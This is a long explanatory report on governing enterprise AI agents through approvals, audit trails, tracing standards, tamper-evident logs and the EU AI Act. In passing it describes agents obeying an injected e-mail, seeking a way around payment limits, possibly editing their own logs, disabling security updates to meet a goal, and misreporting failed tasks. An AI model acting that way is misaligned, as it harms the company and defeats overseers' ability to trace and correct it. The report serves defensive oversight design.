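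A cross-system agent should need human approval before the first step that the company can't undo. Marta's agent should stop before it issues the refund, and the approver should see that the bank details came from an e-mail. An approval step in the payment system is harder to bypass than one in a gateway, but only a gateway that has tracked the whole task can show where the details came from, so large refunds may justify both.

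The approval should cover only the exact amount and recipient the approver saw. If the agent changes the account number after Marta's manager approves the refund, the payment system should hold the refund again. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* cites a classification of six ways software can execute something other than what a person approved.

An agent that clicks through a website may bypass the gateway, but the application can still require a second employee's approval. That requirement protects the company only if the agent can't also use the second employee's login.

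## Audit trails

An audit trail is the set of records that lets a company reconstruct what happened. If a café disputes a refund six months later, the wholesaler has to establish not only that a manager approved it, but also which amount and account the manager saw, where the agent got the bank details and what the payment system then did.

Running the agent again won't show what it did the first time. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners point out that an agent can act differently on an identical prompt, because models have a random element and the surrounding data changes. The wholesaler can reconstruct a refund from March only if its systems recorded the details at the time.

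### What a record must contain

A complete record of Marta's 900-euro refund could look like this:

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Requester | Marta |
| Agent and version | Refund agent 2.3, copy 8, with the name and version of its model |
| Authority | The agent's own account in the payment system |
| Information read | The café's e-mail, its customer record, two payments of 900 euros |
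| Action proposed | Refund 900 euros to the account that made the payment |
| Clearance | Marta's manager, who saw this amount and this account |
| Result | Refund issued, with the payment system's reference |
| Time | Start and end of each step |
| Shared identifier | Task 4071, the same number in all three systems |

An audit trail should record the proposed action and the result separately, because a difference between them can show that the account number changed after approval. It should also include refused actions. If the payment system rejected two earlier attempts, the agent may have been looking for a way around a limit.

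*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends giving each running copy of an agent its own identifier, because a company may run 20 identical copies of which only one has read a hostile e-mail. *SARC* (2026) adds a record of which rules applied and which ones the software checked, so that an auditor can tell a payment that passed the spending-limit check from one that skipped it.

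*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a sample audit record for work that one agent hands to another. The record has fields for both agents, the permissions, the outcome and the task that led to this one, but none for the person who made the original request or anyone who approved it. An investigator would have to use the shared workflow number to find them in another record.

### What each placement records by default

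The usual records differ by placement:

| Placement | Typical record | What may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Adjacent assistant | The user, the time and the files the assistant read | What the user changed before using the answer |
| Workflow-bound agent | Each step of the process and its result | The information the model had when it chose |
| Data-layer agent | The query and the account that ran it | The question behind the query |
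| Cross-system agent | A separate log in each system | The connection between the logs |

When an employee asks Copilot for a draft, Microsoft's audit log records who asked, when, and in which application, along with which files or e-mails Copilot read and their sensitivity labels. Microsoft also lists fields for the agent's version, the model, any policy that blocked a file, and whether Copilot detected a prompt injection in a file. An organisation that has auditing switched on gets these records without further set-up. They contain identifiers for the prompt and response but not the text, which Microsoft stores separately. For agents built in Copilot Studio, another Microsoft tool tries to retrieve the text when an investigator views the event.

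Workday's report on agent activity separates actions "By User" from those "On Behalf Of User", so a request for Monday off and a nightly data job look different, even if the same agent handles both.

Workflow platforms can build an audit trail from their records of each run. *AI Audit Trail* (2026), published by the workflow platform company n8n, describes an agent that declined a loan application. A regulator later asks why, and nobody can answer because there is no record of what the model received. An entry showing only that the step "assess application" ended in "declined" would not help much, so the record also needs the financial data given to the model.

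In the data layer, Priya's query appears in the Databricks history under her own name. An investigator can see from the SQL that the agent counted ended contracts, but may not be able to tell whether Priya had asked about customers who stopped ordering instead. If the agent connects through a shared account, the history may not name Priya either.

### One wrong address in three logs

Suppose a café called Lark complains that its coffee went to 8 Mill Lane, where it won't move until March. Two people had mentioned that address to the wholesaler. Lark's owner had told Marta about the move, and a builder at the new premises had asked her colleague Jonas to send deliveries there immediately. Marta and Jonas had each passed their message to the same customer agent. Three logs contain relevant entries:

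| Time | Log | Entry | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02:03 | E-mail | Marta's account opened the owner's message | 17 |
| 10:02:04 | E-mail | Jonas's account opened the builder's message | 18 |
| 10:02:09 | Agent platform | The agent called "update customer" | 18 |
| 10:02:10 | Customer database | The agent account changed Lark's address to 8 Mill Lane | 18 |

Without the last column, two explanations would fit the record. The agent may have read the owner's message and overlooked the date, or it may have obeyed the builder, who had no right to change Lark's address. The times don't show which happened, because both tasks were under way. The wholesaler wouldn't know whether to add a check on dates or a rule that only a customer's registered contact can change its address.

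The last column lets the investigator search all three logs for task 18 and find the builder's message. The task number still doesn't show what Jonas asked for. If he asked only for a summary of the message, the agent went beyond his request. If he told it to do whatever the builder wanted, he failed to check the builder's authority.

Mishra and Sharad (2026), in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, prove that the problem is a general one. They call the authority that a person gives an agent for some work a delegation. If no entry identifies the delegation behind an action, different ways of assigning actions to delegations produce exactly the same logs, and no later analysis can tell which is right. With d delegations, n actions and no other clues, there are

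possible assignments = dⁿ

so two delegations and six actions allow 64 assignments. In one of Mishra and Sharad's examples, an agent takes five actions in a document store and in Slack, a workplace chat service. Grouping them by time suggests one task, grouping by application suggests two, and grouping by trace suggests five.

A trace uses one identifier to connect a chain of calls across systems, but a retry or a helper agent can start a new trace. In Mishra and Sharad's simulation, a typical delegation was spread over 35 disconnected pieces in one workflow and 55 in another. In their design, a gateway therefore issues a separate delegation identifier, ties it to an authenticated person or service, and links each helper's delegation to the one it came from. If the identifier is missing, the gateway marks the action as "unknown" so that nobody mistakes a gap in the records for an action without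 a delegation. The gateway treats the agent's own labels only as hints, since a manipulated agent could label its actions as part of someone else's task.

The simulation also tested simpler ways of grouping log entries. One recovered a median of 6% of a delegation's actions in one workflow and 4% in another. Two others typically recovered every action, but with median ambiguity scores between 130 and 107,718, where 1 is ideal. The gateway achieves a score of 1 by design, but only for actions that pass through it, so a browser agent acting outside it could leave no entry. Mishra and Sharad work for Splunk, which sells software for analysing logs, and they chose the simulated workloads to stress the simpler methods. The choice of workloads affects how much the gateway improves on those methods, but it doesn't affect the proof.

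### Entries with only one name

If the customer database had recorded only that Jonas changed the address, a reviewer could not tell whether he typed it himself, told the agent to change it, or knew nothing about it. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) warns that systems often log an agent's call as if the user had made it. But an entry that names only the agent account does not show who started the task.

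A token with both names helps only if the application logs both. The names can also be lost later, when one agent summarises another's work. *SARC* warns that an entry such as "the agent decided X" no longer shows who acted for whom, or under what authority.

When several agents work together, the cause of a mistake can be hard to find even if the logs name every agent. In a scenario from the six agencies, separate agents plan a payment, retrieve the data and make the payment. Each handles only a small part, and the logs are too fragmented to show which agent caused an error. The agencies recommend a unified log of everything the agents exchange.

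A complete log can show what happened, but the company has to decide who answers for it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests assigning accountability to roles in advance, so that it doesn't depend on finding a single culprit afterwards. The wholesaler could hold employees accountable for the instructions they give and the agent's owner accountable for missing checks. In the Lark case, the record of Jonas's request would then matter most.

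### Gaps in Microsoft's records

Sometimes the logging itself fails. On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman of the security training company Pistachio noticed that Copilot sometimes summarised a file without the audit log showing that it had read the file. The fault gave nobody new access, because Copilot could still read only files the user could open. But an employee about to join a competitor could have used it to go through confidential documents without leaving the usual evidence.

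Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* gives Korman's account of Microsoft's response. Copilot's behaviour had already changed by 10 July, and Microsoft scheduled the full fix for 17 August. Microsoft rated the fault "important" but declined to give it a CVE number, the public identifier for a security flaw, saying first that customers didn't have to install anything and then that the fault wasn't "critical". On 14 August, Microsoft told Korman it had no plans to inform customers. heise's *AI assistant* reports that another researcher, Michael Bargury, had described the problem at a security conference in August 2024.

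Microsoft's first reason makes sense for the repair, which reached customers automatically. It doesn't apply to the old records, because a company that relies on them in an investigation needs to know that they may be incomplete. Korman goes further, saying that any organisation with Copilot licences probably has a faulty log. He found the fault by accident, which suggests that ordinary users could have triggered it too, but he gives no count of affected records.

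After the fix, Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) repeated the kind of request that had caused the gap and found the files in the log. The log records Copilot's reading of a file as a "CopilotInteraction", so investigators will still miss it if they search only for ordinary file access by the employee. Korman considers this label correct because the employee didn't open the file directly.

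A second gap affected the records of changes to agents. Datadog's *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports that four kinds of change were missing from the log in late August and September 2025, although Microsoft's documentation listed them: changes to an agent's sign-in requirements, its conversation logging, its publication and who could use it. Someone could therefore have opened an agent to anonymous users without any record of who did it. Microsoft fixed the logging by October, but in November Datadog found two of the four missing again. In March 2026, Microsoft said its engineers couldn't reproduce the problem.

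Any customer can repeat Datadog's test. An administrator lists ten actions, carries them out, waits 24 hours and checks whether all ten are in the log. The second gap shows why the test is worth repeating after a fix.

### An agent's own explanation

Suppose the investigator asks the agent why it changed Lark's address, and it replies that the owner requested the change. The model generates this answer like any other text, and the answer can be plausible even if the model has no access to the process that led to its choice. The e-mail log shows that task 18 opened only the builder's message, so the explanation is probably wrong. The e-mail system wrote that entry when the message was opened, and nothing the model said later could change it.

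The six agencies recommend several independent monitoring systems that compare agents' reports with system logs. They also want software to flag any difference between what an agent said it would do and what it did. *CRM-Agent-Bench* showed that such differences are common enough to matter, since agents gave acceptable replies in tasks they had failed.

Notes that the model writes before it acts are more useful than an explanation it gives weeks later. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to log these notes, including the plans an agent rejected and how the information it retrieved influenced it. If the notes for task 18 mention the builder, the investigator has a good lead, though the notes may leave out what actually influenced the agent's decision.

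A log of actions shows that the agent read the builder's message and changed the address six seconds later, but not that the message caused the change. To investigate this, the wholesaler can run the agent on a copy of the data, 20 times with the message and 20 times without it. If the address changes only when the message is there, the message very likely caused the change in task 18, though the test can't prove it.

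### OpenTelemetry and the shared identifier

A shared identifier works only if every product passes it on. W3C Trace Context, a web standard, defines a header that carries the identifier from one system to the next. OpenTelemetry, a widely used open-source project for monitoring software, defines common names for what each system records. It calls each timed step a span. In Marta's refund, the call to the payment system would be one span and the call to the customer database another.

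*The Two-Ledger Model* (November 2026) reports that OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI now cover agents, workflows and MCP, but still have the status "Development". According to Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026), the project moved them to a separate repository in June and had not officially released them by 21 August. Companies can already use them, but field names may still change. The project advises existing tools to keep their older version of the conventions by default, so two products may use different names for the same thing.

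OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers several parts of a usable record, with fields for the agent's identifier and version, the conversation and the model. For a call to an agent, only the type of operation and the model's provider are always required, while the agent's version is required only when available. Mishra and Sharad add that OpenTelemetry can carry a delegation identifier but doesn't define who issues it or how helper agents inherit it. A product can therefore follow the conventions and still not show whose authority the agent used.

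Using OpenTelemetry doesn't automatically connect different agents' logs. The system in *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) has five agents, and each writes its own log with software built on OpenTelemetry. To follow a request, an engineer has to join the logs of all the agents it reached. Passing the trace identifier between the agents would make this much easier.

MCP connections can also leave fragmented records. According to *ExecWeave* (2026), the client's and the server's records stay separate unless the software passes on the trace context. *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (2026) notes that MCP leaves evidence for each message, so an investigator must combine several messages to reconstruct one step. In *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents*, Duraphe welcomes the central access control in MCP's July 2026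 release but criticises the lack of built-in standards for tracing and logging.

Monitoring tools can also save storage by keeping only a sample of traces. A sample is enough to find slow steps, but a tool that keeps one trace in ten will probably have discarded the one that explains Lark's address. Companies should keep every trace in which an agent changes a record.

### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

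An agent that can edit its own log can destroy the evidence of a mistake or an attack. The six agencies recommend running agents in isolated areas without write access to logs. The software around the agent should write the log entries, with a credential the agent can't use.

A hash chain makes later changes detectable. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, and changing a single character produces a completely different one. Each new fingerprint also depends on the previous one:

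fingerprintₙ = hash(fingerprintₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

If someone alters the entry about Lark's address, its fingerprint and all the later ones no longer match. But a person who controls the whole log could recalculate them. The company should therefore regularly send the latest fingerprint to a place where that person can't change it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls this anchoring, and reports that the cybersecurity centre of NIST, the US standards agency, has called for logs that agent systems can't tamper with.

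The method can also help when a supplier runs the agent and keeps the log. *Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026) describes an open-source tool that chains the entries in this way, so the customer can check whether the supplier has edited them. But a chain protects only what enters the log. It would not have revealed the Copilot fault, because the missing file names were never logged.

### Volume and privacy

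The six agencies warn that long chains of reasoning and large amounts of context produce big, repetitive logs. Much of the repetition arises because an agent typically sends the model the whole conversation again at each step. If each of n steps adds s kilobytes, then storing every prompt in full takes

storage = s × n × (n + 1) ÷ 2

If an agent's prompt grows by 10 kilobytes at each of 20 steps, logging the full prompt every time takes 2,100 kilobytes. Storing each new piece once, with a short list of the pieces in each prompt, takes little more than 200 kilobytes and preserves the same information.

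Privacy is a harder problem because the logged text can be sensitive. If Nora asks Copilot to help her write to a colleague who is ill, the log may contain details of the illness long after she deletes the e-mail. Microsoft shows prompts and responses only to administrators with the right permissions, and OpenTelemetry leaves out message text by default.

Records can also create legal costs. Office 365 for IT Pros cites a warning from the law firm Redgrave that the other side in a lawsuit may demand files that the log shows Copilot consulted, even if Copilot used them only briefly during a search.

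If the wholesaler kept no text, though, it couldn't find out what Jonas had asked the agent to do. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* suggests encrypting selected fields, restricting access to particular purposes and managing how long the company keeps the data. The wholesaler could keep names, times, actions and identifiers for several years, but keep the text for a shorter period and open it only for a documented investigation.

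How long records are kept should depend on how late disputes usually arise. Microsoft's audit service charges per record for employees' use of other companies' AI applications, and keeps those records for 180 days. If the loan agent's only records were there, they would be gone when an applicant complained after seven months.

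## Does placement decide how much oversight an agent needs?

Permissions, approval and records differ between placements, so a company might set its oversight rules by placement, with light rules for assistants and strict ones for anything that accesses a database. Trying one task in all four placements shows how well such rules would work.

### One payment in four placements

Alder e-mails Nora's company that it has a new bank account and that its 40,000-euro invoice is due. The company's purchasing application has three rules. A second employee must confirm any change to a supplier's bank details, the finance manager must release payments above 10,000 euros, and nobody may both change an account number and release a payment to that account. After each change, the application notifies the supplier's existing contact. The table assumes a typical set-up for each placement.

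| | Adjacent assistant | Workflow-bound agent | Data-layer agent | Cross-system agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity used | Nora's delegated authority | The agent's own account in the purchasing application | A shared database account | Nora's token for e-mail, the agent's own accounts in the purchasing application and at the bank |
| Rules met | All three, because Nora submits the forms | All three, if the agent uses the same procedures as employees | Data types and keys | Each system's own rules |
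| Rules skipped | None | Warnings on the form | All three | Any rule that needs both systems, such as separating the change from the payment |
| Place for approval | Nora's review, then the second employee and the finance manager | A step before the change and another before the payment | None, unless the company adds a table of proposed changes | The application, a gateway or the bank's release step |
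| Records left | The files the assistant read, and the change under Nora's name | Each step, under the agent's account | The command and the shared account | A separate log in each system |
| Ease of reversal | Nora discards the draft | Staff cancel the change, until the payment leaves | An administrator restores the old number, if anyone notices in time | Staff correct each system separately |

The data-layer agent can't send money itself. But it can mark the invoice as approved, and the application's next payment run will then pay it.

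In every column, once the bank has sent 40,000 euros to a fraudster, the chance of getting it back depends on the bank and on how quickly someone reacts. Nora also needs to phone Alder on the number already in Alder's record in all four cases, because the agent's placement doesn't show whether Alder really sent the e-mail.

The first row also depends less on placement than it appears to. Workday lets an agent in a personnel process use the employee's permissions, and Databricks runs a data agent's queries with the permissions of the person asking. The shared database account is common, but a company can replace it without moving the agent.

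### The same placement with different permissions

The company could give its workflow-bound agent any of three sets of permissions. With the first, the agent can compare Alder's invoice with the order and the delivery note but can't change anything, so a mistake produces only a bad recommendation. With the second, it can also propose a new account number, which the second employee confirms or rejects. With the third, an administrator has exempted the agent's account from all three rules to save time, so it can change the number and release the payment. The agent occupies the same step in all three cases, but only with the third set of permissions can it lose 40,000 euros on its own.

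A data-layer agent with only read permission can't alter Alder's account number. It could leak the number, but its effect on payments needs much less oversight than the exempted workflow agent's. A company that set its rules by placement would mistakenly give the data-layer agent more oversight than the workflow agent.

Permissions don't explain all the differences, though. A rough estimate of the damage from repeated false payments is

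largest loss = largest payment × payments per day × days until someone notices

An agent's permissions mainly determine how large and how frequent its errors can be, while its placement often affects how long they go unnoticed. In an invented example, an agent can cause one false payment of 40,000 euros a day. If it works through the application, the application notifies a supplier's contact, who objects after two days, so the company loses up to 80,000 euros. If it writes to the database, nobody notices until a supplier asks about its missing money 30 days later, and the loss could reach 1.2 million euros. Limiting each payment to 4,000 euros would reduce that loss to 120,000 euros, which is still more than the agent in the application could lose without the limit. A company with a good alert on its supplier table would notice the database change much sooner.

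Placement also affects how precisely a company can set permissions. A purchasing application can let an agent change bank details only if a second employee approves. An ordinary database permission can only allow or block an account's changes to the column that stores those details. Programmers can add the condition with a stored procedure, a small program inside the database, but they are then rebuilding part of the application.

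### Architects who start from the layer

People who design software platforms usually begin with the layer an agent occupies. Salesforce divides a company into four layers: the places where people and agents work, the agents themselves, the business applications and the data. It blames failed AI projects on the architecture rather than the model. The consultancy Bain uses three layers, one for applications and coordination, one for monitoring and one for data.

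A control built into a layer covers every agent that works through it, including agents the company hasn't bought yet. If the purchasing application requires a second employee to confirm new bank details, nobody has to repeat that rule in each agent's instructions. Salesforce warns that a company can't govern its agents if it builds each of them differently. This matters even for the average company in Salesforce's survey, which has 12 agents.

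An agent can sit in a suitable layer and still avoid the rules, as the exempted workflow agent does. Neither Salesforce nor Bain relies on layers alone. Salesforce wants permissions that fit the task and expire, while Bain wants the platform to check permissions each time the agent acts, based on the agent, the session, the sensitivity of the data and the tool.

Bain also recommends transaction limits, kill switches and automated rollback. Rolling an agent back to an earlier version can stop further wrong payments, but it doesn't recover money already sent.

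Bain advises companies to treat agents as separate identities with their own entitlements, not as extensions of a person's session. For payments, the platform should also check Nora's rights, so that the agent can't become a confused deputy.

### The May 2026 joint guidance

Security agencies start from what an agent can do and how much harm could follow. On 1 May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate published guidance on agents with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the US National Security Agency, and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The non-binding guidance addresses developers, vendors and the organisations that run agents, and covers agents from design to daily operation. The agencies want organisations to manage agents within their existing cyber security programmes, because agents are still software and face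 many of the same threats.

The guidance describes five kinds of risk:

- Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than it needs, such as a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings and not just the user's.
- Design and configuration risks come from poor set-up. An organisation may connect a component it hasn't vetted, or separate its agents so poorly that an attacker can move from one to the next.
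- Behaviour risks include goals that an agent pursues in an unwanted way. An agent told to maximise a system's uptime might disable security updates to avoid restarts.
- Structural risks come from the connections between agents and tools. A small fault in coordination can make agents replan and hand work back and forth until the system runs short of capacity, and one agent may treat another's invented answer as fact.
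- Accountability risks arise when nobody can establish which decision in a long chain caused the result.

According to the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an agent's privileges directly determine how much risk it can introduce. The argument is strong because nobody can predict everything an agent might do, particularly if a stranger's e-mail can influence it, but a company can list the actions available to the agent. An agent with no means of releasing a payment can't release one, whatever the e-mail contains.

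A list of privileges can still mislead. An agent that "may change bank details" can change them immediately if it works in the database, but in the purchasing application it can only submit a request that a second employee must approve. The agencies partly allow for this by recommending that organisations isolate high-risk agents, separate agents with different functions and analyse the system as a whole, since reviewing each component would miss faults in how they interact. To follow this advice, an organisation has to know where its agents sit as well as what they may do.

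### Low-risk work and the vendors' case

The most restrictive recommendation is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Changing Alder's bank details and paying 40,000 euros would be both risky and sensitive. An agent could still match the invoice with the order and prepare the payment, but employees would change the bank details and release the payment. The agencies also suggest looking for solutions that need no agent. For example, Alder could sign in to a supplier portal and enter its new account number there, so nobody would have to act on an e-mail.

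The guidance is not entirely consistent about limiting agents to low-risk tasks. Its introduction says agents should do "only" low-risk tasks, while its conclusion advises organisations to begin with those tasks and expand gradually. It also includes controls for high-stakes actions and reports that agents increasingly support mission-critical work in critical infrastructure and defence. The advice to begin with low-risk tasks is more realistic. It lets a company give an agent more authority after good results, provided that a person makes that decision and the agent can't move on to riskier work by itself.

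It is hard to say how many companies already go further than the agencies recommend. McKinsey reports that 40% of large organisations are scaling agents, but it doesn't distinguish agents that pay invoices from agents that summarise them. Bain says few companies have scaled their pilots into reliable operations, but it gives no number, and pilots can also send money to the wrong account.

Vendors argue for much wider use. Salesforce describes agents that write to financial systems, send emails on behalf of executives and approve contracts. It considers it a design failure to require human intervention in every decision or to leave the agent unsupervised. It compares good oversight to airport security, where machines X-ray every bag and staff open only the suspicious ones.

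Approval fatigue is a reason to favor Salesforce's lighter approach. But airport screening works because the machine shows what is in the bag, whereas a fraudulent change of bank details can look exactly like a genuine one. An agent that holds only suspicious changes may therefore let a fraudulent one through. The company should hold every change of bank details for a person to approve, which would take little time because most suppliers rarely change banks. It could let the agent pay smaller invoices to accounts that haven't changed. Salesforce, which sells agents, gives no error rates to show that its approach would be safe for payments.

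### Law that starts from the use

The EU's AI Act classifies systems mainly by their purpose. The European Commission's *AI Act* describes four levels of risk, from prohibited practices to uses with minimal or no risk. High-risk uses include sorting CVs, scoring exams, assessing loan applicants, and running safety components in transport. The high-risk category consists of uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and products covered by the safety laws in Annex I.

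The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 classify a system as high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III of the AI Act. The Act exempts some of these systems if they pose no significant risk of harm, but the provider has to document its reasons before selling them. According to Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software, the exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people.

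Paying a supplier's invoice is not among these uses, so a data-layer agent could cause a payment of 40,000 euros without being a high-risk system. An assistant that only ranks job applicants would normally be high-risk, even if a recruiter reads every application. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that under the draft guidelines, human involvement doesn't affect the classification because it doesn't change what the system is for.

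Dividing the work among several agents doesn't reduce the oversight required either. According to Enzai, which sells AI governance software, the draft guidelines treat agents that work towards one high-risk decision as a single system. Secure Privacy reads them the same way. Both companies sell help with compliance, so a company should check the final guidelines before redesigning anything.

Basing a company's duties on what the agent is used for makes sense for the people the law protects. An applicant whom a company wrongly rejects suffers the same harm whether the ranking came from a chat window or a database query, and usually can't tell which. A company also can't avoid its duties by moving the agent to another part of its software.

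But the Act addresses risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so it does little to help a company protect its own money. It is also hard to classify an agent by use when it can do almost any office task. Classification depends on the purpose the provider intends, and according to Freshfields, another law firm, instructions, advertising and technical documents all count as evidence of that purpose. A provider can't avoid the high-risk category merely by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service.

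The customer can change the classification too. According to Secure Privacy, a company that repurposes a general AI system for one of the uses in Annex III takes on the provider's duties. If Nora's company used an ordinary office assistant to rank applicants, the company might become responsible for much more than supervising the assistant.

### The AI Act's duties and dates

The Act calls an organisation that uses an AI system a deployer. Article 26, reproduced in EdLaw's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, requires deployers of high-risk systems to follow the instructions for use and assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence. Article 14 also makes human oversight a requirement for the system itself, so the provider has to enable it.

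Article 26, as published on SpringLex, requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep automatically generated logs under their control for at least six months. Microsoft's 180-day limit for records of other companies' AI applications would be at least a day too short if the deployer had no other logs. Other laws may require a different period.

These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them from their original date of 2 August 2026. The main dates are now:

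| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the first prohibitions |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the Act, apart from the postponed rules |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in products covered by Annex I |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

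One reason for the delay was that the technical standards, which tell providers in detail how to comply, were not ready. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published a standard on quality management in October 2026 and were still working on the rest.

Outside the public sector, a high-risk system already on the market when the duties for such systems begin is also exempt from them until its design changes significantly. Agents may not keep this exemption for long, because they can get new models and tools several times a year. A company that relies on the exemption should ask its supplier which updates would end it.

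Under a lighter duty that covers all AI systems, including the payment agent, providers and deployers must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy. Since the July amendment, they don't have to guarantee any particular level. The European Union also added a technology code that mentions "Agentic AI". Organisations that assess high-risk systems use the code to state which technologies they are competent to examine, but it doesn't make an agent high-risk.

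### Moving an agent or narrowing its permissions

If a company decides its payment agent is too dangerous, it can change the agent's placement or permissions. Moving the agent is better when the missing check already exists elsewhere. The data-layer agent bypasses the second employee's check, and giving it access to fewer tables wouldn't change that as long as it can still write to the supplier table. If it sends the new account number through the purchasing application's API instead, the company gets that check, the notification and the history without rebuilding them, but only if the API applies the same rules as the form.

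Narrowing an agent's permissions is better than moving it when the checks are in place but the agent can do more than its task requires. The exempted workflow agent should lose its exemption and stay where it is. Moving the agent that deleted PocketOS's database wouldn't have solved the problem, because it already worked through an API and needed a narrower token. Moving an assistant wouldn't end Nora's access to the bonus list either.

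A cross-system agent may need both remedies. If it loses the right to release payments at the bank, it can no longer both change an account number and pay into that account. If the purchasing application sends the payment instead, the same set of rules also covers the change and the payment again.

Narrowing an agent's access is usually quicker than building it a new route through an application. An administrator may be able to withdraw a permission in minutes, while a new route can take weeks to build and test. If an agent is already writing to the supplier table, the company should first make its access read-only and then build the safer route, with employees entering the changes in the meantime.

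To help it choose, the company can run a test in a copy of its systems. It can give the agent an invented supplier's new account number and an invoice for 40,000 euros, then see whether the second employee and the finance manager each receive a request. If both do, the placement is probably suitable for this task, and the company can concentrate on removing permissions the agent doesn't need. If the payment goes through without either request, the company should check for an exemption like the workflow agent's before deciding to move the agent.
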